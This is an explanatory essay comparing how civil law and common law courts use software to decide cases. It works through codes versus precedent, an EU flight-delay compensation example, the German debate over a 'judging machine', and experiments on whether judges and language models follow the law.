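# Automated adjudication in civil law and common law courts

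## The two legal traditions and the kinds of court automation

Automated adjudication is the use of software to decide court cases or help decide them. Courts have kept electronic registers for decades. Newer programs score a defendant's risk of reoffending, summarise a case file, draft a judgment or issue an order to pay. Countries differ considerably over which of these tasks courts may automate. One explanation from comparative law is that most of the world's legal systems belong to either the civil law or the common law tradition, which developed different ideas of the judge's role.

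*The Civil Law Tradition*, by Merryman and Pérez-Perdomo, defines a legal tradition as a set of deeply rooted, historically shaped attitudes towards law. The name of the older tradition, "civil law", can be confusing because lawyers also call any non-criminal case between private parties a "civil case". "Private dispute" is a clearer term for such a case.

### Codes, precedents and judges

In the civil law tradition, which covers most of continental Europe and Latin America, the primary source of law is the code, a single statute that sets out a whole field of law in ordered, general provisions. Napoleon appointed four legal practitioners in 1800 to write the French code. Their Code civil of 1804 had 2,281 articles on family, property, inheritance and contract, in language simple enough for every citizen. In 1873 Germany set up a commission to write its civil code, which took effect in 1900.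 Apple and Deyling (1995), in *A Primer on the Civil-Law System*, describe reasoning from a code as deductive, meaning that the lawyer starts from the general provision and works down to the case.

The common law tradition developed from royal courts and juries in England after the Norman Conquest of 1066 and spread with British rule. Its lawyers derive rules from past judgments, and lower courts must follow the decisions of higher courts.

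The two traditions also recruit judges differently. French and German judges typically join the judiciary soon after university and further training, and rise through the ranks much as civil servants do. English and American judges usually join after years of legal practice. Some American states elect their judges and others appoint them. Under the "Missouri system", which *American and Civil Law Courts* describes, the governor appoints a judge and voters decide some years later whether the judge stays.

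Apple and Deyling, writing for the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts, compare the continental judge to an inquisitor and the common law judge to an umpire. On the continent, the judge selects the experts, questions the witnesses and builds the file over a series of hearings. In a common law court, the parties' lawyers find the evidence and cross-examine the witnesses, and the judge rules on what they present. Apple and Deyling trace much of this contrast to the jury. Twelve laypeople cannot reconvene every few weeks, so the lawyers have to present the evidence in one continuous trial, under strict rules about what jurors may hear. The US Constitution guarantees juries in serious criminal cases and in many private disputes in federal courts, while England now keeps them almost entirely for serious crime. Lay judges in continental courts sit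 beside professional judges, usually for a term of years.

The number of judges partly reflects this difference. Trindade Pereira (2026), in *Amid outcry against France's courts, who has the most and fewest judges*, reports Council of Europe figures for 2022 showing about 11 professional judges per 100,000 people in France and fewer than three in England and Wales, against a European average of 22. A judge who oversees a contest between the parties has less to do than one who leads the investigation. But lay magistrates also hear a large share of English cases, and the figure for England and Wales doesn't count them. France has half the European average, so it may want labour-saving software for reasons unrelated to its legal codes.

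### Where the labels mislead

Common law countries have very large bodies of legislation. The American judge Peter Messitte cites the federal tax code and the uniform penal and commercial codes that state legislatures have adopted. He still considers American law judge-made, because decisions interpreting those statutes become sources of law themselves. Merryman and Pérez-Perdomo distinguish the two traditions by the role of codes, which is central in civil law countries and modest in the United States.

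Continental courts follow their supreme courts, a practice that Apple and Deyling call a de facto system of precedent. In France, for example, the Code civil covers liability for harm done to others only in the most general terms, and modern judges have made most of the rest of that law. The Swiss Federal Assembly wrote the judge's creative role into Article 1 of the *Swiss Civil Code* (1907). A court that finds neither a provision nor a custom must decide by the rule it would make as legislator, following established doctrine and case law.

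Countries within the same legal family also differ from one another. Apple and Deyling compare two appeal judgments on similar questions of liability. The French judgment is about 500 words long and cites no earlier decisions, while the German one is about 2,000 words long and cites three, along with at least three legal scholars. Two cases prove little, but the contrast fits the history, in which professors shaped German law and practitioners shaped French law. Switzerland has no career judiciary of the French or German kind. Its parliaments and voters elect judges, a practice that textbooks tend to present as American.

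Some places combine both traditions. Quebec uses a civil code for private law and common law for crime, and Scots law combines principles from Roman law with binding precedent. *United Kingdom*, part of the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's country-by-country survey of AI in criminal justice, therefore separates England and Wales from Scotland and Northern Ireland.

### A ladder of automation

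The tasks that courts give to software form a rough ladder. The higher the rung, the less of the decision remains with a person.

1. Clerical tools handle text and records without touching the outcome. The Cour de cassation, France's supreme court for private and criminal cases, built LABEL to strip names, addresses and bank details from judgments before publication. A second algorithm flags the judgments that a person should check, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *France* (2026).
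2. Sorting tools arrange what a judge reads, or where a case goes. The Regional Court of Frankfurt has piloted Codefy/ASTRA, which reads thousands of pages of court files, puts the documents into categories and links the evidence, as the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Germany* (2026) records.
3. Risk scores put a number on a person. American judges may consider the output of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when they pass sentence, as Gentile (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power*.
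4. With proposed text, the software supplies a passage that the judge can take over, change or discard. Gentile mentions a British judge who had the chatbot ChatGPT produce legal summaries, used them for a judgment and pronounced the tool "jolly useful".
5. Drafted judgments are whole decisions in preliminary form. ASSIS, at the state court of Rio de Janeiro, writes them with the language model GPT-4 and adapts them to the individual judge's style and earlier rulings. The example comes from Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*.
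6. Fully automated orders take legal effect before any person has examined the claim. Estonia has no "robot judge", whatever the newspapers once reported, but a department of the Pärnu County Court does issue computer-generated payment orders for claims of up to EUR 8,000, and creditors can enforce them like judgments. People still handle jurisdiction and the delivery of documents, so "semi-automated", the word in the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026), may be the more exact one.

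A tool's place on the ladder depends on how people use it. If a judge always follows a risk score, the score in practice belongs several rungs higher. Official inventories also miss a good deal. Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, counted 45 AI and data tools in use or development around non-criminal justice in England and Wales, and found that judges, lawyers and people without lawyers also increasingly use general chatbots informally. Viljar Peep, who manages judicial reform at Estonia's justice ministry, said in 2025 that "nobody really knows" how legal professionals use such tools.

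### Rules, scores and language models

A rule-based program follows conditions that a person wrote in advance. For example, a programmer might write a rule that produces a payment order if the claim is for money, the sum is at most EUR 8,000, and the form is complete. The same input always gives the same output, and anyone who can read the rules can trace how the program reached it. Errors come from the rules themselves, for instance when the programmer has misread the statute or forgotten an exception.

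In England and Wales, reports to the court can draw on the Offender Group Re-Conviction Scale, a statistical score that estimates the chance that an offender will reoffend within two years. It uses the offender's age at sentence, gender, current offence, number of earlier cautions and convictions, age at the first of them, and how quickly the offences accumulated. Statisticians use past cases to work out how strongly each factor was associated with reconviction, and a formula combines the weighted factors into a probability. A score of 60% means that about 60 in 100 people with similar records would reoffend, but it cannot show whether a particular defendant would be among them. Accuracy may also vary between groups. A 2015 study by the prison and probation service found that the predictors in a related system, OASys, worked better for women than for men, for white offenders than for Asian,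 Black and mixed-ethnicity offenders, and for older people than for younger ones.

Developers train a language model on a vast body of text to predict the next fragment of a word, and the model builds an answer one fragment at a time. It does not use hand-written legal rules or a short list of weighted factors. Its wording can change from one run to the next, and it can produce a correctly formatted citation to a judgment that does not exist.

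Which of these count as artificial intelligence depends partly on the definition. The Council of Europe applies the term to systems that infer from their input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Scores and language models fit that description, but a list of hand-written conditions arguably does not, because it infers nothing. Gentile instead treats automated decision-making as a subset of AI. The choice of definition hardly matters for the ladder, because a program's rung does not depend on its sophistication. A payment order needs only fixed rules but sits at the top, while courts use language models mostly for transcripts and summaries, which sit near the bottom.

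### Courts and agencies

Much of what people call automated justice happens outside the courts. Tax offices, benefit agencies and immigration authorities make huge numbers of decisions, and a person who disagrees with one can usually go to court afterwards. This later check is one reason legislatures allow agencies more automation. Estonia has no single act on agency automation. As Nyman-Metcalf explains in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison*, an Estonian agency may automate its decisions where the act for its own field authorises it. Courts are bound by different law, namely the constitutional guarantees of an independent judge and a fair hearing, and the codes of procedure, so an automated tax assessment in Tallinn is not evidence of what an Estonian court may do.

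Courts and agencies are not always fully separate. In English sentencing, the judge receives risk scores in a report from the probation service, which is an agency. Continental terminology can also be confusing, because disputes with the state go to separate "administrative courts". These are courts, although the highest one in France, the Conseil d'État, began as a body of royal advisers.

### Six jurisdictions

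Germany's sixteen states run most of the country's courts through their justice ministries, which also develop much of the courts' software. Ordinary, administrative, labour, tax and social security cases go to separate branches, each with its own supreme court.

Switzerland leaves the organisation of courts to its 26 cantons, which apply federal codes of procedure. The Federal Supreme Court in Lausanne hears final appeals.

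In France, the Ministry of Justice runs the ordinary courts. In May 2026 it deployed Mon Assistant Justice, an assistant that searches, summarises and drafts for judges and staff. The Cour de cassation develops its own tools, and the Conseil d'État manages the administrative courts.

Leichter-Tammisto, a legal adviser to the chief justice, explains that Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs has administered the lower courts together with an advisory council. The government proposed moving most of this work out of the ministry, according to NordenBladet's *The Riigikogu concluded the first reading of two Bills*. The European Commission (2026) reports that Estonia has since adopted a reform of the council.

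The United States has a federal court system and fifty state systems, each of which largely governs itself. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice calls the country's adoption of AI piecemeal, with courts adopting it state by state.

HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), an agency of the Ministry of Justice, runs the courts of England and Wales in partnership with the senior judges. *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* (O'Reilly, 2026) commits HMCTS to using AI only where its use is appropriate, safe and properly controlled.

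### Does the tradition determine what machines may do?

Lim and Akdemir think legal tradition has some influence on court automation. A civil law judge, who directs a case from start to finish, can bring software into any stage of it, whereas a common law judge acts as an umpire and depends on what the parties file. Their evidence comes largely from Latin America. In the Argentine province of Río Negro, a system for tax-debt cases cut the average time to a decision from 6.5 to 2.86 days and had generated about 6,000 decisions by September 2023. Brazil's highest court uses a program called VICTOR to check whether appeals meet the threshold for a hearing. Judges in several common law countries, meanwhile, have expressed serious reservations about using AI to write judgments.

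This comparison is loose because it sets tools used in some courts against the views of judges elsewhere. An overwhelming caseload would also explain VICTOR at least as well as judge-led procedure does. European practice fits the argument badly. German justice policy rejects automated judgments, and when the Cour de cassation reviewed its own needs in April 2025, it found none in judicial decision-making. Estonia belongs to the same tradition, yet its plan for the courts up to 2030 has software managing simpler procedures and helping to draft decisions in standard cases, with judges keeping final responsibility. Lim and Akdemir claim an advantage only for "certain" civil law systems, other things being equal. In *Not a Robot Judge*, Giacalone (2026) lists legal tradition as one of several causes, along with institutional capacity and normative priorities.

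Differences between jurisdictions may come from statutes, court organisation or data protection law rather than legal tradition. A statute may permit or forbid a particular use of automation, and court organisation determines who builds the software and who can refuse it. The most relevant data protection rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on decisions based solely on automated processing. Two of the six jurisdictions help to distinguish the effect of legal tradition from that of data protection law. Switzerland has codes but is outside the EU and has its own data protection act, while England and Wales has precedent but kept a version of the GDPR after Brexit. English rules on court software should resemble American ones if tradition is the main influence, but should be closer to German ones if data protection law is.

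## Is a code easier to automate than a body of precedent?

The belief that codified law suits machines rests on a short argument:

1. A code states rules, each with conditions and a consequence.
2. A judge who applies such a rule makes a deduction: the facts meet the conditions, so the consequence follows.
3. Computers make deductions quickly and reliably.
4. Judging from a code is therefore easier to automate than judging from precedents, where somebody must first work out what rule the earlier cases contain.

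German lawyers call the deductive step subsumption. *A Novel Understanding of Legal Syllogism as a Starting Point* (Adrian, Kohlhase and Rapp, 2021) gives its standard form. The major premise defines a legal concept A by conditions B1 to Bn, the minor premise states that the case C satisfies them, and the conclusion is that C is an instance of A.

A programmer can copy the structure of a code's rules almost directly. Effer-Uhe (2023), in *Überlegungen zur Automatisierbarkeit der Rechtsanwendung*, uses the pattern "if A and B and C and D and not E, then R". For instance, under German law a declaration is void from the start if the person who made it was mistaken about its content, challenged it in time and before the right addressee, and had not confirmed the transaction. The program has to include every alternative and exception, even unwritten ones. A lawyer in an ordinary contract dispute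 doesn't consider whether the parties were old enough to make a contract, but the program must check this every time because it matters in a few cases.

### The judge as mouthpiece and machine

This argument relies on an old view of the judge. Montesquieu wrote in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that judges are only "the mouth that pronounces the words of the law". The phrase has become a standard description of the continental judge, but it comes from his chapter on the constitution of England.

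French revolutionaries distrusted the old royal courts, and a law of August 1790 required courts to turn to the legislature whenever they thought a statute needed interpretation. Prussia tried to leave nothing to interpret by enacting a code of more than 17,000 provisions in 1794. Neither approach lasted. Article 4 of the French Code civil (1804) exposed judges to prosecution if they refused to decide because the law was silent, obscure or incomplete, and a judge who must always decide will often have to interpret. In *Roboter-Richter*, Schunder-Hartung (2021) describes this as a change from a ban on interpretation to a duty to interpret, and asks whether robot judges might bring back the ideal of judging without interpretation.

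The form of French judgments helped sustain that ideal. Until 2019 the Cour de cassation wrote each decision as one long sentence, in clauses that began "whereas". In it, the court cited the provision, stated the rule, applied the rule to the facts and drew the conclusion. The decision was therefore set out as a syllogism, but readers could learn little from it about how the judges had reached their result.

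The German sociologist Max Weber described the judge in *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, as an automaton that takes in files and fees at the top and delivers a judgment at the bottom, with reasons read off from the sections of the code. Weber reported that lawyers angrily rejected this picture, but he thought bureaucratic courts came fairly close to it. He valued the predictability these courts offered business, but he also saw that capitalism had flourished early in England, where courts worked quite differently.

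### A delayed flight, condition by condition

EU Regulation 261/2004 entitles air passengers to fixed sums for certain flight disruptions. Disputes about it are so numerous and similar that the local court in Frankfurt has tested a program called FRAUKE for them. Suppose a passenger flew from Frankfurt to Lisbon in March 2025, when the original 2004 text was in force. The plane was due at 14:00, and its doors opened at 17:25. The passenger claims compensation, and the airline blames circumstances outside its control.

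| Condition | How to settle it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The flight left from an airport in the EU | Look up the airport | Yes |
| The passenger had a confirmed booking at a publicly available fare and checked in on time | Read the airline's records | Yes |
| The flight arrived at least three hours late | 17:25 − 14:00 = 3 h 25 min | Yes |
| The distance determines the sum | Calculate the shortest route over the globe: about 1,870 km | €400 |
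| The airline cannot prove extraordinary circumstances that all reasonable measures would have failed to avoid | Assess the evidence and the event | Open |

The sums are €250 for flights of up to 1,500 km, €400 for longer flights within the EU and for other flights of up to 3,500 km, and €600 for the rest. An airline may halve the €600 if the delay stays under four hours. Calculating the sum takes only lookup and arithmetic, which a rule-based program would do faster and with fewer errors than a clerk.

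However, the subtraction in the table depends on two precedents, and a programmer who had read only the regulation would have written the wrong program. The regulation's text grants compensation for cancelled flights, but for delays it provides only meals, assistance and, after five hours, a refund. The Court of Justice of the EU extended compensation to delays of three hours or more in *Sturgeon* (2009), because those passengers lose as much time as passengers on cancelled flights. In *Germanwings v Henning* (2014), the plane touched down 2 hours and 58 minutes late but opened its doors more than three hours late, and the court decided that a flight arrives when its doors open.

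EU governments agreed in June 2025 on a reform under which airlines would pay compensation only after delays of four or six hours, depending on the flight. Such a change would be easy to program because it changes the numbers in the rule but not its structure.

The "extraordinary circumstances" exception is much harder to automate, because the EU regulation on air passenger compensation doesn't define the term. Since *Wallentin-Hermann* (2008), the Court of Justice has asked whether an event is inherent in the normal activity of an airline and whether the airline could actually control it. An unexpected component failure does not excuse the airline (*van der Lans*, 2015), but a bird strike can (*Pešková*, 2017). A programmer could list these events, but a new kind of event, such as a failure in a supplier's software, would be missing until a court had ruled on it.

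The airline must also show that it took all reasonable measures. Whether it should have kept a spare aircraft in Frankfurt depends on what a spare costs, how often it would help and how much a court may expect of an airline. Once a judge has answered such questions, the remaining steps are again arithmetic. Under *Pešková*, the court deducts the part of the delay that the extraordinary event caused. If a bird strike accounts for two hours of the Lisbon delay, 1 hour and 25 minutes remain. That is below the threshold, so the passenger gets nothing, whereas a different evaluation by the judge would have meant €400.

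### The same claim by precedent

England and Wales kept the regulation after Brexit, with the sums in pounds, so English and German judges apply almost the same text. English judgments show how a court compares cases to decide what the text leaves open.

In *Huzar v Jet2.com* (2014), a wiring defect delayed a flight from Málaga to Manchester by more than a day. Jet2 argued that nobody could have foreseen the defect. The Court of Appeal held that dealing with such defects is part of running an airline, so Jet2 had to pay. Suppose a screw on the runway punctured a tyre on the Lisbon flight, and the passenger relies on *Huzar*.

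The court must first identify the *ratio decidendi* of *Huzar*, the rule on which the earlier decision rests. On a wide reading, an airline answers for every technical fault in its aircraft, including the punctured tyre. On a narrower reading, it answers only for faults that arise in its own equipment, which excludes the puncture. To choose, the court looks at the reasons behind the earlier decision. Parts wear out and fail, and the airline is responsible for maintaining them, but not for clearing runways. This difference between the cases matters legally, so the court can distinguish *Huzar*, leaving the precedent standing but declining to apply it. The Court of Justice reached this result for a screw in a tyre in *Germanwings v Pauels* (2019).

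Not every difference is enough. In *Lipton v BA Cityflyer* (2024) the airline argued that a captain's sudden illness was an extraordinary circumstance. The UK Supreme Court disagreed, because staff fall ill in any business and an airline has to plan for it.

Adrian and colleagues argue that the syllogism fits this procedure as well as it fits a code. Once the court has settled on the narrow rule, it only has to deduce that the rule doesn't apply, because the rule covers faults in the airline's own equipment and the screw was not such a fault. The difficult choice comes before the deduction, as it did when a judge had to decide whether a bird strike was extraordinary.

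Codes still have one advantage, an agreed text. Everyone can read the number 1,500 in the regulation, whereas lawyers can dispute the wording of the rule in *Huzar*, and a later court can restate it. A series of judgments would be unlikely to produce a scale of three distances and three sums. But this advantage comes from detailed legislation, which common law countries also have plenty of, and the English version of the regulation is as easy to program as the German one.

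### Good faith, gaps and vehicles in the park

The passenger claim is a favourable example for codes, because some of their most important provisions contain no usable conditions. Section 242 of the German Civil Code requires debtors to perform as good faith demands, with regard to common practice. In 1923 hyperinflation allowed borrowers to pay off old mortgages with almost worthless paper money, because currency law treated one mark as equal to any other. That November the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest court, nevertheless relied on good faith to allow creditors more than the nominal sum, a result nobody could have deduced from the words of section 242.

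Other provisions only look like programmable rules. Effer-Uhe gives the example of section 826, under which anyone who intentionally harms another person in a manner contrary to good morals must pay damages. It has the form "if A and B and C, then R", but C is "contrary to good morals", and no list of instructions can determine whether conduct meets that condition. Lawyers apply such clauses by sorting the decided cases into groups. Effer-Uhe describes the result as a network of individual decisions that fit together more or less well. A German judge who uses this network works much like an English judge with a line of precedents.

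The gap-filling provision in Article 1(2) of the Swiss Civil Code applies when a court has no rule to use as its major premise. A program could store the instruction "if no rule applies, make one", but it would still need a way to choose the rule. Article 4, which requires courts to decide by justice and equity wherever a statute leaves them discretion, probably matters more in daily practice.

Ordinary words cause similar trouble on a smaller scale. In 1958 the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of doubtful cases, in which a judge cannot simply deduce the answer. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied with the example of a military truck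 that local people want to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that the rule was meant for it. The purpose of a rule can therefore create doubt even about its core.

Hart later compared statutes with precedents in *The Concept of Law* (1961). One father tells his son that every man must take off his hat in church. Another takes off his own hat and tells the boy to copy him. The second boy has to guess whether it matters which hand he uses or how quickly he moves, and whether to do it only before the service or also afterwards. Hart thought the spoken rule avoids much less of this guessing than it seems to, because unforeseen cases also arise under general words.

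Effer-Uhe gives the example of German criminal law, which punishes bodily harm more severely when the offender uses poison. A program can ask its user whether the substance was poison, but then the user has to apply the legal term to the facts. The program can instead use a list of poisons, but nobody can draw up a complete one. It can therefore classify a listed substance such as arsenic as a poison, but it can't classify an unlisted substance as harmless. Even the word "chair" may or may not cover stools, broken chairs and exercise balls, and the answer may vary with the purpose of the statute. Apart from numbers, he finds hardly any legal terms that are entirely free of evaluation.

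These small evaluations multiply because each condition has conditions of its own. Adrian (2021), in *„Künstliche Intelligenz“ und juristische Argumentation*, gives the example of a boy of 16 who spends €50 of saved pocket money on a realistic toy pistol that his parents had forbidden, and whose parents want the money back. To decide whether the boy still owns the banknotes, a lawyer asks whether he transferred them. A transfer requires an agreement, which requires two valid declarations, which require legal capacity or the parents' consent. The lawyer must finally apply the provision on pocket money and decide whether giving a child money to spend freely amounts to consent to a purchase the parents had expressly ruled out. In the model answer it does not, and the shopkeeper has to repay the €50. Adrian, a Nuremberg notary who also teaches legal theory, compares subsumption to endless boxes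 within boxes. A program can check the conditions in the right order, but the statute's wording may leave a question open at any level, as it did here with the parents' consent.

Constitutional rights raise a further problem, because courts have to balance them against each other. When a novelist portrays a recognisable person, for example, artistic freedom conflicts with that person's right to privacy. The legal theorist Robert Alexy observed that each time a court balances rights, it produces a rule that attaches a legal consequence to particular circumstances. A programmer could enter each of these rules but could never enter them all, because the possible circumstances are unlimited.

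Effer-Uhe therefore considers calculating the balance. Each possible solution gets a number between 0 and 1 for how far it realises each right, and the formula x + y − xy combines the numbers for two rights into a score. Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing the novel with small cuts realises artistic freedom to 0.8 and privacy to 0.3, for a score of 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.24 = 0.86. Larger cuts that realise both rights to 0.6 score lower, at 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.84. But if the small cuts protect privacy only to 0.1, their score drops to 0.82, below that of the larger cuts. A machine can easily apply the formula, but it needs these numbers as inputs, and Effer-Uhe concedes that hardly any lawyer could justify them to colleagues.

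### The German dispute over a judging machine

In the German debate, the title of an article by Adrian (2017), *Der Richterautomat ist möglich*, declares that a judging machine is possible and that semantics is "only an illusion". In a later article, Adrian and colleagues similarly argue that a text has no meaning in itself and that readers construct one from how people use its words in context. If human readers do no more than that, a machine that works from the use of words does not obviously lack anything essential.

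But their 2021 article also states that no machine could yet simulate sophisticated legal thinking, because such thinking depends on analogy. No new case matches an old one in every detail, so even in routine subsumption the judge must treat something new as sufficiently similar. In their example, someone who knows only that dogs are mammals can extend the rule to everything "doglike", decide that cats are doglike, and deduce that cats are mammals. The deduction is trivial, and all the legal skill lies in deciding what counts as doglike. Logic alone cannot settle that, whether the judge starts from a section of a code or an earlier judgment.

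*Subsumtionsautomat 2.0* (Kotsoglou 2014) rejected the whole project three years before Adrian's article. It criticised *Recht ex machina*, a book written in the hope of formalising law so that online services could determine legal consequences automatically. Kotsoglou considers a machine that does this conceptually impossible, however fast the hardware.

One of Kotsoglou's objections concerns how formal logic represents legal rules. The rule "if someone commits murder, the court punishes them" becomes T → R in formal notation. This formula is false only when T is true and R is false, so it remains true when a court punishes somebody who committed no murder, which no legal system could accept. The objection is correct about the formula but is a minor problem for the project, because a programmer can add that nobody is punished unless some rule provides for it. Kotsoglou also notes that lawyers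 mean something closer to "if and only if".

His objection from language is more serious. Formal logic requires each expression to keep the same reference wherever it occurs, but in legal German, *Ladung* means a vehicle's load in the road traffic regulations and a summons in the code of criminal procedure. Kotsoglou concludes that nobody can translate law into a formal language without destroying it as a means of communication. He also points out that the book's system relied on legal experts to supply and maintain its formal rules, so people would still be doing the legal work.

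This was a strong case against hand-written rules, but it is weaker against language models, which process a word together with the surrounding text and can use that context to tell whether it means a load or a summons. Kotsoglou also argued that a machine that makes law as well as applying it would need to take its own output as input, which he thought unachievable. Language models do this whenever they write, since each fragment becomes part of the input for the next. This does not refute his philosophical claim that a calculating machine can behave in accordance with a rule but cannot follow one, because following a rule requires understanding and intention. But that claim, if true, would apply even to a machine whose judgments were all correct, so it does not show that the task is technically impossible.

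Others in Germany drew narrower conclusions. Engel (2014), in *Algorithmisierte Rechtsfindung als juristische Arbeitshilfe*, treated algorithms as an aid to lawyers. According to Greco, in *Judicial Power Without Judicial Responsibility*, a paper for a 2022 conference, Engel accepts computers for payment orders and commercial register enquiries but not for penalty orders, which are written convictions without a trial. Greco shares Adrian's conclusion that robot judges are possible, though reluctantly, but firmly denies that the law may permit them.

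Nink (2023), in *Stellungnahme zur Anhörung von Sachverständigen des Rechtsausschusses*, told the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia that a judgment must rest on the circumstances of the individual case and the law in force, not on similarity to groups or an AI system's statistical calculations. This requirement is attractive but hard to reconcile with how judges reason, since courts in both traditions compare cases, and Adrian and colleagues consider similarity part of subsumption itself. Nink's point works better as a demand that any similarity a court relies on be legally relevant. It is relevant that two delays had the same cause, but not that the passengers have similar postcodes, even if that predicts who wins.

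Ambitious claims for legal machines also come from common law countries. The Canadian law professor Benjamin Alarie has predicted a "legal singularity", in which data and machine learning remove practically all uncertainty from the law. Ebenhoch, in *Der singularistische Rechtsdämon*, replies that this is impossible because legal objectivity arises only when people share their subjective views. In Australia, Sourdin's *Judge v Robot* lists translating law into computer code and exercising discretion among the problems facing an AI judge. German authors focus on the same problems, although Sourdin writes in a system of precedent.

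### What language models change

A rule-based program needs someone to turn the law into conditions and the facts into yes-or-no answers, but a language model can start from ordinary text. It can read an airline's letter, identify a bird strike, and compare the event with earlier judgments, even if no programmer listed bird strikes in advance. Because the model reads judgments as readily as statutes, the if-then form of a code is less of an advantage than it was for rule-based programs.

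Tests suggest that codified law is difficult for language models. In *LEXam*, Fan, Ni, Merane and colleagues (2025) compiled 4,886 questions in English and German from 340 law exams, many of them on Swiss law. The models tested struggled most with open questions that required several structured steps of legal reasoning. Rule-based programs are good at working through conditions in order, so the supposed advantage of codes applies largely to that older technology. The models tested are now out of date, so the result is better evidence of where they had difficulty than of what current models can do.

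Research tools for American law make different errors. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani, Dahl and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 questions to commercial tools that searched legal databases before answering. The tools gave false answers, or cited sources that did not support them, between 17% and 33% of the time. Precedent gives a model many opportunities for such mistakes, because it must find the right case, identify the holding and check whether a later court has overruled it. Codified law offers fewer opportunities only when the code contains the answer, and *Sturgeon* shows that it may not. The two studies use different questions and measures, so they can't show which tradition is easier to automate. A better test would give the same model the same passenger claims under the German and English versions of the regulation. Other experiments give judges and models the same cases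 to compare how closely each follows the law.

Case law can also change faster than a model's training data. Adrian and colleagues warn that a single decision can make any amount of old material irrelevant. A model trained on judgments from before *Sturgeon* would have learned that delayed passengers receive no compensation, which was wrong the day after that decision. Developers can reduce this problem by giving the model current judgments along with the question, but the model must still give one new decision more weight than hundreds of older ones.

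The supply of judgments matters in both traditions. Effer-Uhe compares trained systems to Hercules, an imaginary judge created by the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Hercules knows every past decision and finds the answer that fits them best. With enough data, a system might fit new awards for pain and suffering into the existing pattern more consistently than human judges do. German courts regularly produce shoplifting judgments from which a system could learn, but too few judgments on poaching, or on attempted killings with an unusual combination of mitigating factors. A system trained on so few judgments overfits, meaning that it learns the peculiarities of individual cases instead of a general pattern.

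He cites an English system trained on about 100,000 decisions of the financial ombudsman, who settles complaints against banks and insurers. It predicted later outcomes with 86.6% accuracy, though the original report was no longer online when he cited it. Predicting who wins is also a smaller task than writing a reasoned decision. Still, the ombudsman has to decide what is fair and reasonable, a standard about as open as good faith. If the figure is right, having many similar decisions to learn from made up for the lack of precise rules.

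For systems that learn from past decisions, a country's publication policy may matter more than whether its law is codified. Adrian (2020) told students that German courts had not published even 2% of their decisions, let alone in machine-readable form. Harvard's law library, by contrast, has scanned about 6.7 million American decisions and put them online for free. Codification doesn't explain this gap, since a country with a code can publish its judgments too. France, for example, passed a law in 2016 to open its court decisions to the public.

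## Do judges and language models follow the law? The experiments

Formalism is the view that judges decide cases by applying legal rules. Weber's automaton, which reads its judgments off the code, is an extreme version of it. Realism is the view that other considerations also influence judges, such as policy, morality or sympathy for one of the parties. It began with American lawyers in the early twentieth century, who thought traditional scholarship was wrong about how courts reach decisions. The two views differ by degree, since a judge can take a precedent seriously and still give some weight to who the defendant is.

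The dispute affects what court software ought to imitate. If judges mostly apply rules, a program that applies them more reliably is an improvement. But if judges also soften rules that work badly, the program would remove a useful practice that few judgments openly mention.

Published judgments are poor evidence of whether judges follow the law. Most disputes end without one, and no two cases have the same facts, so a researcher who sees a court treat two defendants differently can't be sure why. In an experiment, judges receive versions of the same file that differ in one detail, so researchers can test whether that detail affects their decisions. Experiments also suit language models, because a model's training data may include published judgments and their outcomes.

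### A war crimes appeal with two defendants

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The real case concerned Momčilo Perišić, the highest-ranking officer of the Yugoslav army, who had supplied the Bosnian Serb forces while they attacked Muslim civilians. The trial chamber convicted him of aiding and abetting their crimes. In 2013 the appeals chamber overturned the conviction because the prosecution had not proved that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. The judges in the experiment had to decide whether the law requires help to be specifically directed towards the crimes.

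The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant. Each file contained one of two real precedents. In one, the tribunal had held that specific direction is unnecessary, which supports the conviction. In the other, it had held that specific direction is necessary, which supports reversal. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. This made four versions of the case, and each judge saw only one.

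The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but they upheld the two defendants' convictions at rates that differed by 45 percent. Law professors had predicted in a survey that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent, other legal points and policy, but not the defendant's character.

A formalist could reply that the precedent was persuasive, not binding, so a judge could reject it without breaking any rule. Spamann and Klöhn themselves call it weak. The defendant's remorse might also bear on what he had known and intended during the war. Finally, only about 30 judges took part, and three of them wrote reasons for upholding the conviction and then voted to reverse it. In a group that small, three slips change the percentages noticeably.

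Spamann and Klöhn later ran the same experiment with 91 students from elite American law schools. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024), they report that the precedent influenced the students and the defendant's character did not, the opposite of the earlier result. Either professional experience makes people less formalist, or students treat the case file as an exam.

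### The same appeal in seven countries

In *Judges in the Lab* (2021), Spamann and seven co-authors gave the same case to 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States, who decided the appeal and set a prison sentence. The researchers varied the defendant, the precedent (now in three strengths) and an "anchor", a low, medium or high number with no legal bearing on the sentence. The computer recorded which documents each judge opened and for how long.

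The researchers did not find that the American and Indian judges spent more time on the precedent or followed it more often than the others, as they should have if legal tradition shaped how judges work. Judges' use of the documents and their written reasons differed between countries, but not between the common law and civil law groups. The effect of precedent was barely detectable. The researchers estimated that it was smaller than the effects of the defendant's character and the anchor, and they ruled out an effect much larger than those.

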